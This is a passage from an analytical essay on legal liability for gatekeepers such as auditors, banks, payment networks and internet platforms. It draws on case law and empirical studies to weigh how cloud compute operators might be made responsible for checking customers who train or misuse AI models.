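The gatekeeper runs the same checks here under strict liability as under negligence, but strict liability adds about twice as much to the price because the gatekeeper also pays for the two wrongdoers it couldn't have caught. If the honest clients had a surplus of only 3, they would leave under strict liability but not under negligence. Hamdani's price effect is therefore a reason to prefer negligence when many wrongdoers are undetectable.

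Strict liability has two advantages that the table doesn't show. The gatekeeper keeps looking for better checks, since every additional wrongdoer it catches saves it 100. Courts also avoid the sometimes expensive task of deciding how careful the gatekeeper should have been. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy considers this second advantage decisive for companies that vouch for securities. His *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) argues that "due diligence" defenses lead firms to do costly work they might otherwise avoid. Law firms, for example, spent huge amounts of time investigating securities offerings and then gave extremely narrow legal opinions about them. Tuch lists a similar problem among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability, namely that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing their clients' wrongdoing.

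Applying a negligence standard also requires knowing what reasonable care is. A court can compare an auditor's work with decades of professional practice. Nobody has comparable experience of checking AI customers, so a cloud operator would have to guess what a judge might expect several years later. Operators might do far more checking than is useful, or far less, depending on how nervous or optimistic they are.

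An actual-knowledge standard, which holds gatekeepers liable only for misconduct they know about, protects honest customers from higher prices but also gives gatekeepers a reason not to look for it. The standard works best where outsiders can see misconduct and report it, as on a message board. Outsiders can rarely see what a customer is running inside a data center, so a cloud operator would seldom receive a complaint about a secret training run.

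A fixed duty gives the gatekeeper certainty, but its quality depends on whoever writes the list. In the last row of the table, the gatekeeper has no legal reason to replace the outdated check, even if a better one would cost no more. A legislature could reduce this problem by updating the list often, or by withholding the safe harbor from a company that ignored an obvious warning sign. But each exception brings back some of the uncertainty the safe harbor was meant to remove.

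### Strict liability with a limit

Unlimited strict liability could bankrupt a gatekeeper over one client. Partnoy and another legal scholar, John Coffee, proposed limiting it but disagreed about how.

Partnoy's 2001 proposal would make gatekeepers strictly liable for a percentage of the damages a company pays for securities fraud. Each gatekeeper would negotiate its percentage with the company in advance and disclose it to investors. The law would set a minimum, perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the damages or the amount of the gatekeeper's fee. An auditor that agreed to 10 percent would owe $2 million if its client settled for $20 million. Each gatekeeper would be liable only for its own part in the offering, so a law firm generally wouldn't pay for false figures in the audited accounts.

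Coffee preferred to limit liability to a multiple, such as 10, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the client. The gatekeeper would act as an insurer up to that limit. Partnoy (2004) describes this proposal in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* while arguing against it. Coffee excluded lawyers. He thought his limit would bankrupt fewer gatekeepers and be easier to get through Congress.

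An auditor could owe more under Coffee's limit than under Partnoy's after a small fraud, but less after a large one. Partnoy cites an average audit fee of $1.3 million among 1,240 US companies, which would put Coffee's limit at $13 million for a typical auditor. On a $20 million settlement, that auditor could owe the full $13 million under Coffee's plan but only $2 million under a 10 percent version of Partnoy's. Partnoy's version becomes harsher for that auditor when the settlement exceeds $130 million. A 10 percent share of Cendant's $3.5 billion settlement would have been $350 million, while an auditor that earned $20 million a year from such a client would have owed at most $200 million under Coffee's plan.

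Partnoy's main criticism is that revenue has no necessary connection to harm. He says a gatekeeper would owe the same multiple of revenue whether a fraud did $100 of damage or $100 million, and so would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. His point about small frauds is weaker if the multiple is only a ceiling, as he describes it elsewhere in the article, because a $100 fraud would then cost the gatekeeper no more than $100. He is right about large frauds, because once the damage exceeds the ceiling, the gatekeeper has no further financial reason to keep it from growing.

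He also objects that a revenue limit makes it harder to charge risky clients more. If an auditor adds $1 million to the fee of a suspicious client, its maximum liability rises by $10 million. Under a percentage rule, it can raise the fee without increasing its liability. This is a real advantage of the percentage rule, because in Hamdani's analysis honest clients are driven away when gatekeepers cannot price clients separately.

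Coffee distrusted the negotiations on which Partnoy relied. Only four large audit firms remained, and he doubted that they would compete to accept more liability. Investors might ignore the percentages during a stock market bubble. Managers might prefer an auditor with little at stake, because such an auditor would be easier to talk into risky accounting. Partnoy took this last point most seriously, and it was his main reason for wanting a legal minimum.

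Neither plan fits compute well. Partnoy's measures the gatekeeper's share by what the primary wrongdoer actually pays. If an anonymous group trains a dangerous model and disappears, it will pay nothing, so the gatekeeper's 10 percent share will also be zero. To close this gap, a legislature would have to base the percentage on the harm itself, and then a large enough disaster would again exceed what the operator could pay.

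Coffee's formula may suit cloud operators better than auditors, at least for the risk of customers training dangerous models. A customer that spends $100 million on compute can train a much more powerful model than one that spends $100,000, so revenue is some indication of the possible harm. It is a much weaker indication of the harm from misuse of finished models, because a fraudster can do a lot of damage with a cheap subscription.

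### Platforms, bystanders and the fear of chilling innovation

Auditors examine one client at a time, while online platforms serve millions of users they barely know. Economists have only recently begun to model platform liability seriously. Spier and Van Loo combine this work with older research on accidents and conclude that economics doesn't justify broad immunity for platforms.

In one of the models they draw on, by Spier herself and the economist Xinyu Hua, a key consideration is whether the injured person is a bystander outside the platform's network, whom the platform has no financial reason to protect. Most of the possible victims of a dangerous AI model would be such bystanders, since they never rented a chip from the cloud operator.

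Hua and Spier also compared strict liability with negligence. They found that both rules can lead to efficient precautions when users pay for the platform, but that strict liability does better when the service is free. A likely reason is that a careful platform doesn't have to compensate injured users under negligence, and a free service can't lower its price to make up for the risk. Cloud customers pay, so this argument for strict liability is weaker for compute than for social media. It also concerns harm to users, so it is little help in choosing a rule for harm to bystanders.

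Spier and Van Loo also give weight to what a platform earns from bad actors, which liability is supposed to offset, and to its ability to prevent harm. They argue that with automated monitoring, platforms can now catch much more misconduct than they could when lawmakers wrote the existing immunities. They also note that in product liability, scholars in the 1980s criticized rules that held sellers strictly liable for harm they could not have prevented, and courts cited this research when they made exceptions. The same reasoning would favor a cloud operator that could show that no available check would have exposed its customer's misconduct.

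Supporters of immunity argue that liability would slow innovation. In 1996, the US Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from much of the liability for what users post. Congress said it wanted to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market" for the internet. Judges and lawmakers worried that without this protection, companies would cut back their services or go out of business.

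There is a sound economic argument behind this worry. A cloud operator earns only a small part of the value its customers create. If a startup uses rented chips to discover a drug, most of the benefit goes to patients. Under strict liability, the operator would pay for the harm its customers do to strangers but wouldn't collect anything for the good they do to strangers, so it might turn away customers whom society would want it to serve. This also weakens the earlier defense of a closed market, which counted only the honest clients' own benefits. And a large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over many more customers than a small one can. (Cloud companies have made their own objections about the cost of customer checks.)

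Spier and Van Loo reply that lawmakers assumed this chilling effect without much evidence. They say Congress was "legislating in the dark" in 1996 because no body of research on platform liability yet existed. They cite a 2017 study of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that high liability can encourage innovation as well as discourage it. Fear of lawsuits increased demand for new technologies, and on average this effect was larger than the chilling effect. Something similar could happen with compute if liable operators bought better tools for verifying customers.

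The study refutes the idea that liability must reduce innovation. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the demand it describes came from people adopting technology to protect themselves from liability. A verification tool for cloud operators would be that kind of innovation, but a startup's drug model would not, and the startup might still lose its access to chips. Spier and Van Loo call for liability as a "carefully wielded sword" and would weigh chilling effects against the harm prevented. That is reasonable, but none of these models measures how large the chilling effect would be for cloud operators.

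### When US courts hold ordinary suppliers liable

In the United States, a company that merely provides an ordinary service to a wrongdoer is usually not liable for helping. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, which arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A gunman killed 39 people there on behalf of the terrorist group Islamic State (ISIS). One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal law on aiding terrorism, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family said the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms, and had profited from advertisements on its content.

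The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they were playing some part in ISIS's activities, but held that aiding and abetting requires a conscious and blameworthy effort to help the wrong succeed. The justices reasoned that a court can more easily infer that a company meant to take part when its help is direct and extraordinary, and needs stronger evidence of intent the more remote the help is. The companies had an "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" relationship with ISIS, much like their relationship with everyone else. The Court also found no general duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for crime, and observed that legislatures had created such duties by statute when they wanted them.

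Its opinion left room for exceptions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test* quotes the Court as saying that a supplier might be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group especially "dangerous wares". The Court's example was *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case about a company that supplied morphine by mail. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a 2025 decision that compares the two cases, the company sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, when a typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. That is at least 300 times as much morphine. The company also offered him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the authorities warned it.

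In *Smith & Wesson*, the Mexican government sued American gunmakers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the gunmakers knew it. But the claim failed because the gunmakers sold to independent distributors and Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the gunmakers had helped with. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the decision, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), objects that companies have no incentive to reduce harm to others when the activity that causes it is profitable. Spier and Van Loo start from the same economic concern. But the Court was deciding whether the gunmakers had taken part in a crime, and a company can lack good incentives without taking part in one.

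The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a contractor for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that linked particular connections to illegal copying. According to Sony, Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for copyright infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

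On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that a customer will infringe and continuing to serve them is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected a test requiring only knowledge and a material contribution, which appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) points out that Sony's account would fit an electric company too, since it also makes its customers' infringement possible.

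Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule too generous to providers. She imagined a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. He is openly gatekeeper shopping, yet under the majority's rule the provider can sell him a connection without risking liability, even though it knows why he lost the last one.

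### What the cases imply for compute

None of these decisions concerns AI chips, and *Cox* is a copyright case, so applying them to compute involves some guesswork. Still, a cloud operator that rents standard machines to thousands of customers on standard terms looks well protected, because its service has many lawful uses and it usually treats a wrongdoer the same as everyone else. An aiding-and-abetting suit would probably fail unless the operator knew a good deal about what that particular customer was doing.

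The protection looks weaker for very large, custom arrangements. Cox knew which connection someone had used for infringement, but not which person in the household or coffee shop was responsible. An operator that builds a cluster of tens of thousands of chips for one customer knows who the customer is, and may have negotiated the design, financing and delivery with them. If the operator knew that the customer was planning something criminal, a court might see the arrangement as more than arm's-length service. An order far beyond what the customer's stated business could use might also count as evidence, as the quantity of morphine did in *Direct Sales*. But large orders are normal in AI, so size alone would prove very little.

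Resale makes liability even less likely. Cox sold service to smaller internet providers, which had their own customers, and Sotomayor compared these sales to the gunmakers' sales to distributors. In both cases, the supplier didn't control the middleman and couldn't tell which of the eventual users would break the law. A cloud operator whose customers rent out its capacity, or a chip company that sells through server makers, could make the same argument.

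The law on aiding and abetting therefore gives most compute suppliers little reason to investigate their customers. What they learn can only add to their legal risk, even if knowledge is rarely enough to make them liable. A government that wants more checking will probably have to legislate, and the Court has left that option open. The majority in *Cox* said that when Congress makes one party liable for another's wrongs, it ordinarily does so expressly, and the Court made a similar point in *Taamneh* about duties to remove content.

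*Cox* also shows that a safe harbor gives companies little reason to act unless they would otherwise be liable. Since 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has offered a safe harbor to internet providers that have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Providers valued it because they feared liability without it. Sotomayor argued that the majority's new rule had made the safe harbor obsolete, and Cox's own lawyer conceded that it would no longer do anything. The majority answered that the statute had only created defenses and never imposed liability. A compute law that merely promised operators immunity for checking customers would have the same weakness, because it would protect them from lawsuits they would probably win anyway. Congress would also have to create the liability, or fine operators that skipped the checks.

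## The record of auditors, banks and internet intermediaries

Governments have relied on gatekeepers in auditing, banking and internet services for decades, with very different results. Investors relied on auditors' concern for their reputations, regulators gave banks detailed duties, and internet companies faced a mix of lawsuits, statutes and private pressure.

### Enron and the limits of reputation

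Enron used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents that fall, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies soon afterwards. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

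In theory, Andersen's concern for its reputation should have prevented this. Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of a book by John Coffee, starts from the premise that an auditor maximizing its own value will never approve a false statement if doing so costs it more in the long run than it earns in extra fees. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, according to Knowledge@Emory (2002). That was a lot for one client, but Andersen had more than 85,000 staff, by Auburn University's account, so the fees came to about $600 per employee, too little for a sensible firm to risk its existence.

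Fox's explanation is that the individual partners who approve accounts have different interests from the firm. A partner who brings in large fees earns more and rises faster, while all the partners share the damage from a bad audit. The bigger the firm, the smaller each partner's share. Losing Enron as a client would have been a nuisance for Andersen but could have been a disaster for the partner in charge of the account.

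Firms know about this problem and can guard against it. Andersen had a central group to review difficult judgments, but Fox reports, from Coffee's book, that the group lost influence in the firm's last years and that the Enron team apparently didn't need its clearance. Andersen did even worse at WorldCom, a telecoms company with its own huge accounting fraud. Its auditors there correctly guessed in a brainstorming session that managers would be most likely to inflate profits by recording ordinary expenses as long-term investments, but didn't test for it because they wanted to please the managers and win more consulting work.

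Consulting also made up about half of the auditor's fees from Enron. FindLaw lists $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Coffee gave slightly higher figures in an interview with Multinational Monitor. This mix let managers punish an uncooperative auditor discreetly. A company that dismisses its auditor has to tell investors, who may wonder what the auditor found, but it can cut back a consulting contract without telling anyone. Managers also had more reason to apply this pressure in the 1990s, because more of their pay depended on the share price.

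Andersen's conduct probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because hundreds of companies had to correct their published accounts in this period. Coffee told Multinational Monitor that Andersen wasn't grossly different from its large rivals, which all sold consulting to the companies they audited. Andersen may still have been a bad firm. Fox notes that it had a disproportionate number of the failures, and Coffee believed that its clients would eventually have driven it out of business even without a prosecution.

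Legal liability also did little to reinforce auditors' concern for their reputations. Coffee lists a decline in auditors' exposure to lawsuits among the causes, and in 1994 the Supreme Court had ended private suits for aiding and abetting securities fraud. Enron is therefore good evidence against relying on reputation alone, but much weaker evidence about strict gatekeeper liability, which Andersen didn't face.

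Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made auditors report to a committee of independent directors instead of the chief financial officer, though the client still pays them. Andersen's case shows that a firm can be financially independent of a client while the person making the decision is not, so a regulator who looks only at the client's share of the firm's revenue will miss that person's dependence.

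### Several gatekeepers on one deal

Besides Enron's auditor, the gatekeepers that failed included the board, the lawyers, the investment bankers and the rating agencies, according to an interviewee on PBS. Having this many gatekeepers did not prevent the fraud, though it might seem that an objection from any one of them would be enough to stop it.

Tuch argues in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that gatekeepers often depend on one another to stop a fraud. Earlier scholars had assumed that a single gatekeeper worked on a deal, or that each of several could stop a fraud independently. But the auditor sees the accounts, the law firm sees the contracts, and the fraud may be visible only to someone who has read both. Tuch compares gatekeepers in this position to joint tortfeasors, the legal term for people who together cause a single injury.

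An invented example shows why dividing the liability between them may not help. Suppose a fraud will do 100 of harm, and the auditor and the law firm each hold half the evidence. Reviewing it costs each of them 20. Together they could stop the fraud for 40, and the law makes each pay 50 if the fraud goes ahead. An auditor that expects the lawyers to do their half will spend 20 to avoid losing 50. If it expects the lawyers to do nothing, its own 20 would be wasted, because it would owe 50 anyway. Both can end up doing nothing, even though their combined liability equals the full harm. (If either could detect the fraud alone, the danger would be different: each might leave the work to the other.)

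Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed that gatekeepers report any suspicion to a regulator, who could combine information from different reports. A gatekeeper that reported would receive immunity if it continued to act in good faith. Tuch supports the idea but shows how hard it is to set the scope of the immunity. If it's narrow, an underwriter that reports a suspicion has proved that it saw a warning sign, and may then have to investigate more thoroughly to escape liability under the older rules. Broad immunity would let the underwriter file a report and stop looking. Tuch would also encourage gatekeepers to share information with one another, because they might not become suspicious otherwise.

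Gadinis and Mangels based their model on the rules against money laundering, which Tuch says have proven effective. Much of the evidence on banks is less favorable.

### How banks check and report their customers

Auditors are gatekeepers because they vouch for a client. Keller (2022), in *The Public Role of Banks*, points out that banks also fit Kraakman's definition of a gatekeeper, even though they don't vouch for anyone. Keller also notes that the law requires a bank to guard the public against its customer, which conflicts with the bank's normal duties to follow that customer's instructions and keep the customer's affairs confidential.

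A bank has to play all three of Kraakman's roles. As a bouncer, it identifies each new customer and, if the customer is a company, tries to find the real people who own it. As a chaperone, it monitors transactions, usually with software that flags unusual ones for staff to examine. If something still looks wrong, it acts as a whistleblower by filing a suspicious-activity report with the authorities, without telling the customer. International standards require a "risk-based approach", which means checking riskier customers more thoroughly.

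According to GAO, Congress's audit office, US banks generally have to file a suspicious-activity report when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, and they file a separate report on cash deposits of more than $10,000, suspicious or not. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

There are a great many of them. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million cash reports. (Casinos, money-transfer firms and others file as well as banks. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) attributes about 2.19 million suspicious-activity reports in calendar 2025 to banks, savings associations and credit unions.)

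Estimates of the cost come mostly from the industry. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 15 members and estimated that each suspicious-activity report takes 21.4 hours of work. At that rate, all 2.19 million filings would require about 23,000 full-time employees, but the rate probably doesn't hold for all filings because every bank in the survey had at least $100 billion in assets and an interest in lighter rules. At the 11 banks that GAO studied, identity checks made up 29 percent of the cost of complying with these laws in 2018, and reporting made up 28 percent.

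### What investigators do with the reports

Official figures suggest that investigators rely heavily on the reports. IRS criminal investigators searched the data in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, and the main subject had at least one filing in almost 89 percent of investigations (IRS, 2026). FinCEN says 464 agencies have access to its search tool. At the FBI, 47.6 percent of active investigations in the organized-crime drug program had links to such reports, but only 15.1 percent of active international terrorism investigations did.

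These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because an investigation can be linked to a report that didn't help it. In two-thirds of the IRS investigations, the main subject had a cash report on file, but anyone who runs a busy restaurant may have several. A more useful figure is the 11.7 percent of investigations that started from a filing of some kind. The Cato Institute (2026), which is critical of the system, estimates that the IRS conducted 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025. On that estimate, about 300 began with a filing, in a year when institutions sent in more than 26 million suspicious-activity and cash reports. Other agencies will have started cases from filings too, so those 300 are only part of the benefit.

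Most cash transaction reports go unread. According to GAO figures cited in Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 percent through FinCEN's portal. A Bank Policy Institute study found that about 4 percent of 640,000 suspicious-activity reports filed in 2017 led to follow-up.

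Banks have a financial incentive to file reports that investigators don't need. Suppose a report costs $1,000 in staff time, and failing to report a customer who turns out to be a launderer costs $10 million in fines. To minimize its expected costs, the bank would report any customer with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to such a fine, since it doesn't pay for the investigators' time. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed that higher fines can make this problem worse, because reports on nearly every customer give the government little information about which ones are suspicious. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on one bank, TD. The number of reports has grown, but this doesn't prove that banks are filing needless reports to avoid fines, since fraud may have grown as well.

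### Intercepted money and abandoned customers

FinCEN's rapid-response program, which helps victims of online fraud, has the best results. Victims and their banks reported about $363 million in stolen funds to it in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million to victims during the year. Victims know that a crime has happened and can say where the money went, so banks don't have to guess which customers are criminals.

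The results look much poorer when there is no victim to raise the alarm. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize or freeze well under 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money passing through the world's financial system. Europol later estimated that European authorities finally confiscate about 1.1 percent of criminal profits. Both percentages rest on a guess, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. But even if the UN's guess at the total were 50 times too high, the share intercepted would be only 10 percent.

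Fear of penalties has also led banks to drop whole groups of customers, a practice called de-risking. A money-transfer firm that serves a poor country may bring a bank only modest fees, while investigating the firm's customers properly is expensive and a mistake could lead to a huge fine. In 2015, a California bank that handled a large share of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, mostly by people supporting relatives, closed the accounts of the money-transfer firms involved.

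Banks have dropped other banks as well. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks*, found that the number of relationships banks use to make cross-border payments for one another fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018. The retreat was greater in countries with weak controls on illicit money, which suggests that banks were responding to real risk, though rather indiscriminately. It may also have been counterproductive, because a money-transfer firm without a bank account can still move cash by courier, and couriers don't file the reports that banks do.

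### Asking 3,773 firms for an anonymous company

Interception figures can't show whether gatekeepers carry out their checks. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this directly by posing as customers for shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts. If nobody records who is behind such a company, police who trace dirty money to it can go no further. International standards therefore require that authorities be able to find the real owner, which in practice depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their clients for identification.

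In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their taxes and liability and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what identity documents the firm would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random. In the "placebo" version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, the customer worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption. In a third, the customer worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism. Other versions mentioned the rules, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

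Of the firms that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification and 22 percent didn't ask for any. Many firms never answered, so both figures are lower as shares of all emails. The table gives some results from outside the main US sample.

| Type of email | Sent | Offered a company with no ID | Required certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
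| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Warning about penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offer to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

The firms treated the corrupt-looking official and the harmless consultant almost the same. They were warier of the possible terrorist, but still offered an anonymous company in about one case in 18. Offering extra money made firms less likely to demand certified documents but not more likely to waive identification altogether, a more complicated effect than the study's summary implies.

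Most of the firms that never answered were not refusing out of suspicion. When the researchers wrote to them again, asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that email too.

The study also measured the ease of gatekeeper shopping with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers an untraceable company. The count was 12 for the international sample, 7.8 for rich countries and 25.2 for tax havens, so tax havens did best despite having the worst reputations. But each approach is only an email, so an industry can be almost useless as a barrier even when 96 percent of approaches fail, as they did in tax havens. If firms' answers are independent, someone who writes to 20 firms in tax havens has about a 55 percent chance of success. With the overall count of 12, the chance is more than 80 percent.

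American firms did particularly badly. Only 10 of 1,722 asked for notarized documents, and 41.5 percent of those that replied asked for no identification. The United States didn't license or regulate these businesses, while several countries that did so had nearly perfect records. Enforcement seems to matter more than knowledge of the rules. Telling firms about the international standard made no real difference, but mentioning that the IRS enforced disclosure reduced the share of American firms offering anonymous companies from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

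A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, although governments had tightened their rules in the meantime and some had opened public registers of company owners. Firms offered a company without identification in 10 percent of approaches, up from 8.7 percent, and complied fully in 5.6 percent, down from 9.7 percent (Findley, Gullo and colleagues 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The two rounds covered different groups of firms, so this isn't strong evidence of a decline. The British register didn't verify its entries, which included a "Mr. Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven". In the earlier round, countries with stricter laws had more compliant firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation.

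Banks proved no more discerning. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies with different risk profiles and requested accounts from the world's internationally connected banks. The banks treated risky and harmless companies almost alike, and the amount of money on offer made just as little difference. This fits poorly with the economic theory of gatekeepers, since a bank that weighed profit against liability should have responded to one or the other. Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that banks may be following routines rather than making that calculation. In 2019 David Lewis, then executive secretary of the body that sets the international standards, called the preventive measures a "tick-box process" with a "100% failure rate".

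### What the critics may be missing

Defenders of the system reply that its main benefit is deterrence, which interception figures can't measure. A drug dealer who can't just deposit $1 million in cash has to split it into small deposits, buy a business to disguise it or pay a professional. If the professional charges 10 percent, the dealer loses $100,000 even if the authorities seize nothing. The expense and trouble may deter some criminals from committing the crime.

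Guy Ficco, who heads the IRS's criminal investigators, says criminals break up their transactions to avoid detection. This suggests that the reporting rules change behavior, and it also means that small transactions can be useful evidence. Nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report of under $20,000, so a much higher reporting threshold would remove some reports that investigators use. Even an unread report stays in a database and may matter years later if its subject comes under investigation.

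These are reasonable points, but the deterrence argument needs evidence, because supporters of any failing program could say the same. A good test would be whether launderers charge more after a country introduces stricter checks. A high fee alone proves little, since criminals would pay something to hide their money even if banks checked nobody.

Deterrence is also a weak answer to the shell-company experiment, which tested the checks directly. A check that a criminal can get around by sending a dozen emails isn't much of a deterrent. The better defense is that the failures were uneven. Firms in Jersey and the Cayman Islands asked for identification while firms in Delaware often didn't, and the researchers conclude that rich countries were unwilling rather than unable to enforce the rules. If so, the lesson from banks and company-formation firms is that a duty to check customers needs inspectors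 who test whether the checks work, as the researchers did with their fake customers. If inspectors only count completed forms, firms have little reason to do more than complete them.

### Payment networks and the spam trade

Online sellers of counterfeit goods need a web address, a computer to host the site and a way to take payment. Any company that supplies one of these could be a gatekeeper. *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, by the legal scholar Mann and Seth Belzley, argues that payment companies are an especially good choice because there are few of them and a seller who loses access to one will find it difficult to move to another. Moving a website to a new host is much easier, since thousands of companies around the world rent out space on their computers.

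Mann and Belzley also suggest a light duty called a "hot list", in which the government or someone else identifies the wrongdoers and the payment company only has to refuse transactions with them. This removes most of the detection work that banks do badly. They don't recommend liability for viruses and hacking, because they think intermediaries already have enough commercial reason to act.

Congress took a similar approach to online gambling in 2006, when it required payment companies to block money going to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, then one of the largest poker companies, stopped taking American customers almost at once. Some rivals stayed, and in 2011 US prosecutors accused them of disguising players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewelry and golf balls. The law drove out the companies that cared about staying legal and made business harder for the others, but those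 others left only after a criminal prosecution.

Research on spam tested Mann and Belzley's idea more precisely. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced three months of junk email to the businesses behind it. They recorded which companies supplied the web addresses and hosting, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money. The emails came from huge numbers of infected computers and linked to websites that constantly changed. But a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and software that the spam advertised.

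The difference was how hard each supplier was to replace. A spammer who lost a web address could register another within minutes for a few dollars. To accept cards, the spammer needed a bank willing to vouch for the business to Visa or Mastercard, and few banks wanted such customers. Opening a new account could take days or weeks, and the bank might hold back some of the spammer's earnings as security.

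A follow-up paper, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), examined the effects of attacks on this weak point. Companies whose products the spammers were copying made test purchases, identified the bank that processed them and complained to the card networks. The networks could penalize the bank, so the bank had a strong reason to close the seller's account. Sellers who faced persistent complaints lost account after account, and one marketer complained online that Visa was doing them severe damage. Some of the organizations behind the sellers closed.

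The sellers fought back by opening accounts under false descriptions of their business and screening orders to keep out investigators, though the screening also turned away some real customers. Brand owners had to keep making purchases and complaints, and products without a determined owner got less protection. The intervention made the trade harder and less profitable without ending it. But it took only a few people making purchases, while the spam filters that everyone else relied on left the sellers' income largely intact. The lesson is to look for the supplier that a wrongdoer would have most trouble replacing, even if another supplier is closer to the misconduct.

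### File sharing after the gatekeeper disappeared

The same approach wouldn't have worked against people who copied music, because they weren't selling anything, so there were no payments to block. Zittrain explains that large-scale copyright infringement used to require a business, since somebody had to pay for copying and distribution. The internet made infringement on that scale possible through small favors among friends and strangers.

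Copyright owners had a gatekeeper at first in Napster, which started in 1999. It let people download songs from one another's computers but kept the index of songs on its own servers. A court ordered Napster to block copyrighted music, and it shut down in 2001. Its successors, including Grokster, distributed software that worked without a central index.

The music and film companies sued anyway, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that Grokster could be liable because it had encouraged infringement. Zittrain judges that this defeat had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. People who had the program could keep using it whether or not the company existed. Zittrain also expected internet providers to become less useful as gatekeepers, as newer networks hid their users' identities.

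Zittrain predicted that copyright owners would turn next to software developers, who might have to design programs that they could alter or disable after installation. This would restore a point of control, but everyone would bear the risk that a developer or a government could disable programs for reasons other than stopping piracy.

Enforcement against Napster may still have been worthwhile, since it made copying less convenient for a while and gave legal music services time to develop. But the case also shows that a gatekeeper's control can depend on a technical design that wrongdoers are free to change. Payment networks remained effective gatekeepers for longer because spammers' customers wanted to pay by card, and spammers could not change that by rewriting software.

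### What separated the successes from the failures

Having few suppliers helps only if the gatekeeper, including the employee who decides, would lose little by dropping the customer. Auditing in 2001 was about as concentrated as card payments, with five large firms, and a big company that lost one of them would have had few alternatives. But Enron didn't need to leave Andersen, because the people who audited it wanted to keep the account. By contrast, no single spammer mattered to Visa's business.

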